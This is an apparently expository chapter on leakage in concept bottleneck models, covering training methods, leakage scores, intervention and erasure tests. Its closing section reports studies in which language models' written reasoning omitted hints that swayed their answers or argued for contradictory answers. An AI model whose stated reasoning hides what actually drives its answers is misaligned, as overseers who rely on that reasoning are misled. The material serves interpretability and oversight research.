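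In *joint* training, both networks learn together from the usual weighted sum of losses, with a single weight, λ, for all the concept losses. The main loss can now change what the encoder outputs. The table compares these training methods with an ordinary network and with a side head that predicts the concepts. Errors are root mean square errors for knees and percentages for birds.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
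|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| No concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Concepts on a side head | 0.425 | – | 16.2 | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it raised the error by about 6.5 percentage points, and joint training removed most of that increase. The side head did best on the bird task, so someone who wants only accuracy has no reason to use a bottleneck there. The advantage of a bottleneck is that correcting a predicted concept can change the answer, which isn't possible with a side head.

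The bottleneck also saved data on knees, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which every relationship is linear and the two parts train independently. With a very large training set, the bottleneck's excess error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

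where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, this is 0.1. Ten clean labels then teach the model far more than one noisy grade does.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose the second network computes a knee's grade as 0.6 times the joint-narrowing score plus 0.4 times the bone-spur score, each from 0 to 3. The encoder outputs 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the grade is 2.4. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0. The second network runs again, and the grade drops to 1.2.

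Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but best once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its second network had been trained on true concepts.

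In a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the ten predicted concept values with the correct ones made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. The second network had evidently learned to use those ten numbers as something other than the ten concepts.

The joint bird model also had λ = 0.01, and corrections didn't help it, although they helped the other two bird models. This may be partly because its second network takes log-odds as input. A concept that is certainly present has infinite log-odds, so Koh and colleagues substituted a high value from the training data. When they gave the second network probabilities instead, corrections worked, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

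Koh and colleagues point out that the bird results are also optimistic. Their simulated expert never makes a mistake, and because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, each correction gives the model information about the species.

### How a concept can carry the answer

Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept. The encoder outputs 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B. Both values round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. The true concept label is 1 for every bird, so it carries no information about the species. But the second network can identify every bird correctly from the encoder's output by answering "A" above 0.8 and "B" below it.

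This is leakage. Rounding the concept's value removes it, but the second network can then only guess between A and B. Accuracy also falls from 100 to 50 per cent if an expert correctly confirms that each bird has black wings by setting the value to 1, because every B then looks like an A.

Joint training favors this code. With cross-entropy losses, outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 give an average concept loss of 0.23, compared with 0 for outputs of 1, but the main loss can fall from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to almost 0. The total loss is therefore lower for any λ below about 3. A larger λ may only make the code subtler, since outputs of 0.99 and 0.97 give an average concept loss of just 0.02, and a second network with large enough weights can still separate them.

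With more concepts, the encoder can convey the class through the differences between concept values, so no single value has to reveal it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an encoder that rates "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the second network can tell them apart by comparing the two values.

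### Does it happen in real models?

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee model with one concept at a time. A single concept shouldn't be enough to grade a knee well. When they predicted the grade from the true value of one concept, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model, also given only one concept, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50. With all ten concepts, its error was 0.42, so the other nine added little.

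The sequential and independent models did about as well as the true concepts, with errors between 0.56 and 0.79. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that provides the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

They also mapped which pixels affected each bird concept, and found that the "wing pattern" prediction depended on the whole bird and the "leg colour" prediction didn't depend on the leg. This is weaker evidence. They concede that their mapping methods may not suit the task, and an encoder trained on labels shared by a whole species can get the leg colour right by recognizing the species.

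Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so every concept label was "no". They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two outputs. The second network reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

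Training had not rewarded the encoder for conveying anything about whether digits were odd or even. But its score for how much a digit resembled a 4 also carried enough information about the digit's shape to help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The same thing would happen with species A and B if B's wings were a little glossier and the encoder was less sure about them.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave the model labels for only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a model that uses only those two concepts can be at most 75 per cent accurate. The jointly trained model scored above 90 per cent because its labelled units also carried information about the third concept.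 They still did when the model was given a spare unit for that concept, and the spare unit didn't reliably learn it.

These results also make accuracy a poor guide to whether the concepts are relevant. In another test, the true concepts predicted the answer correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while an encoder's outputs did so 95.9 per cent of the time. Squashing those outputs to between 0 and 1 lowered their accuracy to 89.5 per cent, even though the concepts were the same.

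### Rounding the concepts

The obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, known as a hard concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the answer. Ordinary graded concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

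Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty, though. Havasi and colleagues preserve it by sampling. If the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.7, the second network receives a 1 in about 70 per cent of the draws and a 0 in the rest, and the model averages the resulting predictions. Because the second network trains on true concept labels, it cannot learn a code in which values such as 0.7 and 0.9 carry extra information.

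An encoder can also let each concept depend on the ones before it. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show fur or scales. An encoder that draws the two concepts independently will give the animal both in a quarter of the draws. If it draws "fur" first and uses the result when drawing "scales", it can avoid impossible combinations.

Hard concepts can't supply information that the labels lack. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports that Havasi and colleagues' hard-concept design correctly classified 68.9 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, compared with 73.8 per cent for an ordinary concept bottleneck. On birds, with only some of the attributes, the figures were 75.5 and 77.6 per cent respectively.

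Rounding also doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues invented 100 concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images. The true yes-or-no values of these meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.4 per cent for the encoder's graded outputs. The information behind the 78.3 per cent is in the labels themselves, so this isn't leakage of the kind seen with the two bird species. A long enough list of arbitrary questions can describe an image quite well, but the answers wouldn't count as an explanation.

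### Side channels and embeddings

If the concepts are incomplete, the designer can add a side channel for the missing information. In Havasi and colleagues' version, the encoder also outputs a few unlabelled yes-or-no values, and the second network takes both these and the concepts as input. In the example, the black-wings value could stay at 1 while an unlabelled value distinguished A from B.

This side channel bypasses the labelled concepts, so they no longer account for the whole answer. Koh and colleagues point out that it may also carry information about a labelled concept. If an expert changes "black wings" to "no" while the side channel still indicates black wings, the second network receives contradictory inputs.

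Havasi and colleagues let the user decide whether to accept this. A small extra network estimates the unlabelled values from the labelled ones alone, and the model can use these estimates in place of the real side channel when the concepts have to explain everything. Comparing the two modes also shows how much is missing. Their completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. For A and B it is zero.

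Concept embedding models, a design from 2022, make each concept much larger. The encoder computes two vectors for "black wings", v₊ for present and v₋ for absent, and passes on

p · v₊ + (1 − p) · v₋

where p is the probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p to 1 or 0. Since the encoder computes both vectors from the photograph, v₊ can differ between A and B, and the second network can still separate them after an expert has confirmed the black wings. Training also corrects concepts at random, so the second network gets used to it.

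The drawback is that a vector of, say, 16 numbers can also hold a lot of information unrelated to wings. Almudévar and colleagues found that, on two of their five datasets, concept embeddings held clearly more unlabelled information than the hidden layer of a network trained without concepts.

### Penalizing everything but the concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that an ordinary concept bottleneck was never much of a bottleneck. Its loss requires each value to contain the concept, but nothing in the loss prevents it from containing the rest of the picture as well. Their minimal bottleneck adds a penalty on

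I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

which is how much the value Zⱼ reveals about the input X once the concept label Cⱼ is known. It is zero if all birds with black wings get the same distribution of values.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so the method uses a substitute. It sets a target of 3 for a concept that is present and −3 for one that is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the encoder's output. The penalty for each concept is then half the squared distance between the output and its target. As log-odds, A's 0.9 is about 2.2 and B's 0.7 is about 0.85, so the penalties are 0.32 for A and 2.3 for B. Both penalties shrink to zero as the outputs converge on 3. The noise also helps because it masks small differences that a second network could otherwise detect.

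Leakage was measured as the percentage by which the bottleneck reduced uncertainty about attributes that weren't among the concepts. The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets contain pictures of simple objects, and the task in both is to name the shape.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Leakage (%) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
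| Shapes3D | Leakage (%) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Leakage (%) | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Birds | Leakage (%) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |

Concept accuracy hardly changed. On the simple pictures, a strong penalty works as intended, and the collapse in answer accuracy shows how little the answers had depended on the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues say this drop shouldn't count against the method, and they are right if the aim is an answer based only on the concepts.

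The weak penalty on Shapes3D is less reassuring. Measured leakage was only 2.5 per cent, yet the model named every shape correctly, while models that received only hard concepts got about 30 per cent right. Information about shape must still have been leaking, but the measurement missed it because it covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed almost none of the measured leakage. Most people would want to use the penalty on more varied images, where Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult.

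### The case against any leakage

A doctor who reads "bone spurs: 0.7" wants to know whether the model has detected bone spurs. If concepts leak, the 0.7 might reflect uncertainty about spurs, or it might encode something else about the knee. The doctor can't tell which without studying that particular encoder, which the bottleneck was meant to make unnecessary. In this respect a leaky bottleneck can be more misleading than an ordinary network, whose hidden values aren't labeled as medical findings.

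Leakage also distorts estimates of which concepts matter. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with a missing concept, one of the known concepts seemed more important to the answer than it was, because its value also carried information beyond the concept itself.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the models used image backgrounds as a shortcut. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. Species share concepts, so a concept such as "black wings" appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them. Concept predictions that leak extra information could still carry information about the background. That risk is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show it, because the joint model did as well as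 the independent one.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognizing reptiles however well it is trained. People won't use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative, so the practical choice is between controlled leakage and no concept model.

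Leakage is benign, on this account, if the model keeps it away from the concepts. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, and let R be all the remainders together. There are two conditions:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The first, sufficiency, requires the remainders to hold everything the input reveals about the answer that the concept labels don't. The second, localization, requires the part that a correction changes to be as informative about the answer as the concept label, given the other concepts (the subscript −i means all concepts except i). The code of 0.9 and 0.7 fails because it stores the species in the number that an expert would overwrite. A model passes if it outputs 1 for black wings and records the difference between A and B elsewhere.

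To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, which is the main loss computed after setting every concept to its true value. With the code of 0.9 and 0.7, this makes every bird look the same, so L_int is at least 0.69. If the model moves the difference to a remainder, L_int can fall to zero. Minimizing L_int provably achieves sufficiency, assuming localization. Localization itself is supported only by the paper's hypothesis that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the corrected value is simpler than storing the same concept twice.

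### What the experiments establish

The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird attributes. One model had these 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled values, an extremely leaky design. Correcting its concepts improved its accuracy only when it was trained with L_int. With that loss, it also identified 73.3 per cent of the birds before any correction, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained bottleneck. L_int made other leaky designs respond to corrections too, and similar patterns appeared on four more datasets.

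Leakage doesn't necessarily stop people from correcting a model, contrary to what some critics said, but it matters a great deal where the leaked information is stored. With only 9 of 85 attributes on a set of animal photographs, some models stored it in the concept values themselves. Even with L_int, these models started out more accurate than the independent bottleneck, then lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

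The paper also claims that such a model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The leaky model predicted its concepts about as well as the independent one. But the encoder with outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 has perfect concept accuracy, so concept accuracy can't detect leakage.

The other comparison covered the second network's weights. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in the leaky model were also among the five largest in the independent model. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent models trained from different random starts, and only 2.01 for a leaky model trained without L_int. This is good evidence that L_int makes the model use its labelled concepts much as an independent model does, but it shows little about how much the answer depends on them. The extra 26 points of accuracy had to come from something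 other than the 22 labels. Comparing the five largest weights can miss that contribution, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones and the unlabelled values can be as large as training makes them.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems wrong. If the second network receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully explain its answer, even a bad one, though they can't account for the true species. A doctor who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections has good reason to prefer the leaky one, but a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis from the listed findings would, with that model, be relying on 500 numbers that nobody has named.

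## Testing whether later computation uses the readable output

Concept accuracy can't reveal how much a leaky model like Espinosa Zarlenga's relies on its unlabelled numbers. To find out, someone has to change what the later layers receive and see what happens to the answer. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Draw every route by which information can reach the final output.
2. Measure how accurate the readable output is on new examples.
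3. Swap or correct the readable output and run the later layers again.
4. Close the other routes and repeat the swaps.
5. Erase the information from the hidden values.
6. Repeat the tests on data that differ from the training data.

### Routes and accuracy

A diagram of the network sometimes settles whether later computation uses the readable output. PARA-Drive has no connection from its displayed objects to its planned path, so the path can't depend on them. If there is a connection, later layers can use the readable output but may not use it. The diagram should show the numbers that later layers receive, which usually aren't the words on the screen.

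High accuracy on new examples shows that the output usually matches its labels, but it shows very little about how later layers use that output. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two concept bottleneck models that name simple 3D objects. Both models got almost every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model trained with a concept-loss weight of 0.1 still answered correctly, while the accuracy of the model trained with a weight of 0.01 fell to about 33 per cent.

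### An invented example with 200 swaps

A correction replaces a wrong value with the right one, so it changes nothing if the readable output is already right. A swap is more informative in that case. The tester takes the readable output from one example and puts it into another that has a different right answer.

Suppose a voice assistant chooses among 20 intents, and its later layers receive both a transcript and audio features. The tester keeps the audio features of "set an alarm" and swaps in the transcript of "play some music". After 200 swaps of this kind, the (invented) results are:

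| Intent after the swap | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the new transcript | 60 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 130 | 65 |
| Something else | 10 | 5 |

The 60 cases are good evidence that the later layers use the transcript at least some of the time. If the swaps had only made the network pick another intent at random, about 4 of the 70 changed answers would have matched the new transcript.

The 130 unchanged cases suggest a bypass, because the audio features still carry the original command. A reverse swap, which keeps the transcript and replaces the audio features, can test this. If the bypass explains the unchanged cases, the answer should follow the new audio in roughly 130 of 200 reverse swaps. The tester also needs a harmless swap, in which the new transcript comes from someone else saying the same command. Any changes in the answers would then come from the swapping itself, which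 might account for the 10 odd cases.

The transcript does not necessarily decide 30 per cent of ordinary answers. In ordinary use, the transcript and the audio agree, and the later layers might rely mainly on the transcript, falling back on the audio only when the two conflict.

### Edits outside the normal range

The network produced each swapped transcript for some recording, but corrections by hand can create inputs that never occurred in training. If an expert sets "white wings" to 1 and forgets to set "black wings" to 0, the second network receives a description of a bird with wings of both colours, and its answer may reveal little about how it handles real birds.

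Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after corrections as proof of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck. They add that leakage may be present even without a fall. The first claim seems too strong when the expert corrects only some of the concepts, because an unfamiliar combination of concept values could also lower accuracy.

The test fails for concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues found that those with more leakage may respond better to corrections. Training includes corrections, which can reward the encoder for putting extra information about the answer into whichever of a concept's two vectors a correction will select.

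### Correcting only some concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed that leakage is benign under two conditions, sufficiency and localization. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper he co-wrote, finds these conditions inadequate. It proves that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

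Suppose an encoder outputs a bird's wing colour, and a second network uses that output to distinguish a black-winged species from a white-winged one. In a tenth of the photographs, glare makes the encoder output the wrong colour, but an unlabelled value in its output marks the glare. The second network learns to reverse the colour whenever that mark is present, so it classifies every bird correctly. If an expert then corrects the encoder's colour output for the photographs with glare, the second network reverses the corrected colour too, and accuracy drops from 100 to 90 per cent.

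Training with L_int, the main loss computed with every concept corrected, addresses this kind of harm in the fully corrected case. But a real bird model might have 50 concepts, and an expert will probably correct only three or four. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, the loss rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2 per cent of the orders.

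Their remedy is another auxiliary loss:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)) ]

Here ℓ(S) is the main loss after correcting the concepts in the set S, and i is one more concept to correct. E averages over training examples and random choices of S and i. Training penalizes any correction that makes the answer worse. A stop-gradient on the predicted concepts keeps the encoder from lowering this penalty by changing its concept predictions.

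Adding L_mono to L_int cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and left species accuracy at about 78 per cent. The average size of the worst rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Even 0.0054 is small compared with the 0.0198 from training without L_int, so the figure of 91.2 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. But these losses are averages over all the test birds, and an expert corrects one bird at a time. The harm to individual birds could be much larger.

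The harm was greater when the 50 attributes gave less information about the species. This is a reason to test partial corrections whenever the concept list is incomplete, making the corrections in orders that a real expert might choose.

### Closing the bypasses

In the voice assistant, the tester can replace the audio features with their average over many recordings, so that they no longer identify a command, and repeat the 200 swaps. If the answer now follows the new transcript in 185 of them, the later layers can work from the transcript alone, and the original command had been reaching them through the audio features. If the answer still stays unchanged in 130, the original command is reaching them by a route missing from the drawing.

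Average features are also unfamiliar to the network, so it might use the transcript only because it can't interpret the features. Features from a random recording are realistic but introduce a competing command. Retraining the network without the audio route avoids both problems, but it produces a different network, so it doesn't show what the original one did.

Even with every bypass closed, the readable numbers themselves can still leak. Two papers from 2025 try to measure how much.

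### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues' main score, concepts-task leakage, compares what a predicted concept reveals about the answer with what its true label reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted value, cᵢ the label and y the answer. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at a concept. If the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the label reveals 0.2 bits of it and the predicted value reveals 0.5, the score is 0.3. For the black-wings code it is 1, the maximum. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their labels do.

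Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost by correcting every concept ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score. CTL's correlation was lowest on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the comparison.

CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss a code that depends on the difference between two concepts, such as "fur" and "tail". It also subtracts one total from another, so a predicted concept that has lost 0.2 bits of its proper meaning and gained 0.2 bits of something else will score zero.

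Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by taking all the concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the amount by which the predicted values reduce uncertainty about the answer when the true labels are already known. The estimate is the difference in average loss between a classifier trained on the labels alone and one trained on both the labels and the predicted values. If the average losses are 0.9 and 0.6 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits.

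The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the two classifiers perform. Makonnen and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known amounts of leakage, and the estimates generally rose and fell with those amounts. But some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. This can happen if the second classifier does worse than the first despite having more information. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results, and random forests gave the least reliable.

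A high score on either measure shows that extra information is available to the later layers, but not that they use it, so the swaps are still needed.

The scores can also help identify the cause of leakage. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear second network for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage, but it leveled off above zero. They recommend checking, before training anything else, how well a separate network can predict the answer from the true concept labels. If it does badly, a stricter concept loss probably won't be enough.

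### Training against leakage

In a study of news articles with pictures, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned CTL into a loss. Their model reads an article's abstract and its picture, scores 195 concepts such as "athletic performance", and sorts the article into sport, music, food or technology. For each concept, the loss is

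L_leak = ( [Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)] / H(y) )²

where Î is a smooth estimate of mutual information, so that training can follow its gradient. Because of the square, a predicted concept that reveals less than its label also incurs a penalty.

Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had clearly different typical values for food, music and technology, although none of these has much to do with sport. Later in training, the three values were almost the same. Adding the loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, or 73 per cent, while accuracy fell from 98.18 to 97.97 per cent. Replacing the linear last layer with a more flexible one that learns a curve for each concept reduced leakage by 30 per cent on its own.

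A model trained to lower a score can be expected to have a low score, so the corrections are better evidence. Of the four methods that Moreau and colleagues compared, theirs was the only one whose accuracy kept improving as they replaced more predicted concepts with the recorded values.

The independently trained model improved at first and then got slightly worse. Its last layer had learned from the recorded concepts, so it could not have learned a hidden code. This is another sign that a drop after partial corrections doesn't always come from leakage.

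The results were worse on the bird photographs. With the larger of two pretrained networks, the independent model leaked less than their model (0.025 against 0.045), which reached 85.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.8 per cent without a bottleneck. All these comparisons also treat the concept values as true, but for the news articles, other networks produced those values by measuring how similar each text and picture was to the name of a concept. Corrections with such values show that the model agrees with those networks, but the networks' values for "athletic performance" may not match what a person means by it.

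### Probing and causal tests

A leakage score comes from a probe, a model trained after the main network to read information from its hidden values. A probe can detect only that information is present. In a causal test, researchers change the hidden values and observe the output, so they can detect whether the network uses that information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes two causal tests that start from a probe. Amnesic probing tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the information the probe found, by removing that information and checking whether the behaviour changes. Activation patching tests whether changing the information is enough to change the behaviour, by swapping the corresponding part of the hidden values between two inputs that differ in the probed property. The 200 transcript swaps were a test of the second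 kind.

If the transcript and the audio both carry the command, erasing only one may not change the assistant's response, because the other is still available. A tester who erased only the transcript could wrongly conclude that the assistant never uses it.

### Erasing a property

To erase a property, the tester trains a linear classifier to predict it from the hidden values h. The classifier has a direction, w, along which it separates the groups. Removing that direction gives

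h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), h′ is (1, −1), and the classifier can no longer detect the property. But another classifier may find it in a different direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new classifier on the remaining values, removes its direction too, and repeats this several times. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) cautions that this may remove only what a *linear* classifier can use. Later layers can combine the remaining values in other ways.

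Removing many directions can also damage a network regardless of what information they carry. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore includes a control that removes the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does at least as much harm, the test gives no evidence that the network used the property. In the Cascade Equivalence study, random erasure alone sometimes did serious damage.

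A second control gives the erased property back as an extra input. If performance recovers, losing that property probably caused the drop. This matters because, as *Amnesic Probing* warns, erasing one property can also erase others correlated with it. Removing "is a question" from the voice assistant's audio features, for example, might also remove the speaker's rising pitch.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that INLP failed the random control in two of three cases, because random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did. Two more precise methods passed in all three cases. Mean projection removes only the direction between the groups' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents a linear classifier from detecting the property. Performance also recovered better with these methods when the property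 was restored, so there is now little reason to start with INLP.

In the voice assistant, erasing the command from the audio features is most useful. If the answers then follow a swapped transcript much more often, and random erasure does not have this effect, the bypass was carrying the command.

### Repeating the tests on different data

A readable output that is accurate on its training data may be wrong on the data where people rely on it. *Post-hoc* concept models are particularly at risk. Their designers freeze a pretrained network, train a small layer to turn its hidden values into concepts, and train a classifier on those concepts. The concept labels usually come from another set of images or from a model that matches pictures with text.

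Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a good final score is weak evidence that such concepts are meaningful. When they replaced the concepts with meaningless random mixtures of the hidden values, accuracy was almost as good, provided there were as many mixtures as concepts. A few hundred of these mixtures preserve most of the information in the hidden values, and the classifier can learn to recover it.

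They then used artificial images of shapes, for which they knew every concept, and attached two classifiers to the same concept layer. One learned from the layer's outputs, as usual. The other applied the true rule linking concepts to the 36 classes, so it could succeed only if the layer's outputs represented the intended concepts.

| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Learned classifier (%) | True rule (%) |
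|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images, correct labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very different images, correct labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| The task's own images, a quarter of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| The task's own images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| The task's own images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

CLIP compares pictures with text, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a description. None of the failures were visible when the learned classifier was used. In the last row, the true rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

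Random mistakes in the labels did hardly any harm because they average out, but systematic mistakes don't. For example, if a labelling model labels a picture "boat" whenever it contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water. Under the paper's assumptions, wrong labels are harmless if their errors are uncorrelated with the network's hidden values. None of the labelling models tested in the paper met this condition.

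Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful when it predicts the right concepts on the task's data. This definition is closer to accuracy than to whether later layers rely on the concepts. They report that a model can be unfaithful in this sense without leakage, and can leak even when its concepts are faithful. The second claim has good evidence, since the concept layer in the first row made no mistakes, yet its learned classifier had a higher leakage score than the classifiers whose concepts came from other images.

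The evidence for the first claim is weaker. One leakage score is zero for the true rule by definition, whatever concepts it receives. A score like Makonnen and colleagues' was also close to zero, but the true concepts determine the class in these images, so there was no uncertainty for leakage to reduce. The general point still holds, because a concept can be wrong without leaking useful information, and leakage scores aren't designed to detect that.

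They also offer a low-effort warning of poor transfer for cases where nobody has labelled the concepts in the new data. They trained a simple classifier to tell the old images from the new ones using the network's hidden values. The more easily the classifier succeeded, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on birds. If the classifier succeeds easily, the tester should label some of the new data and repeat the swaps there. If the results change, the readable output may have become less accurate or the later layers may now rely on it less, so the tester also has to measure accuracy again.

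### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. This text is a pass-through intermediate, because the model reads it while producing the answer but can also bypass it by reading the question directly. A tester can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or swap in the steps from another problem. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part that changed, although the model may also have detected the mistake and ignored it.

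Researchers have also looked for causes of a model's answer that its written reasoning leaves out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours one option. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

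*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on reversed pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that argues plausibly for "yes" both times can't have reached both answers through sound reasoning. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradiction in 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, did so in 0.04 per cent.

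The same model did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The hint test counts omissions on questions designed to sway the model's answer, while the paired questions catch only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction. Neither figure measures how faithful the model's reasoning is in general, and newer models may behave differently. Some developers avoid directly rewarding the text of the reasoning, because training could then make the text look better without changing how the model reaches its answers.
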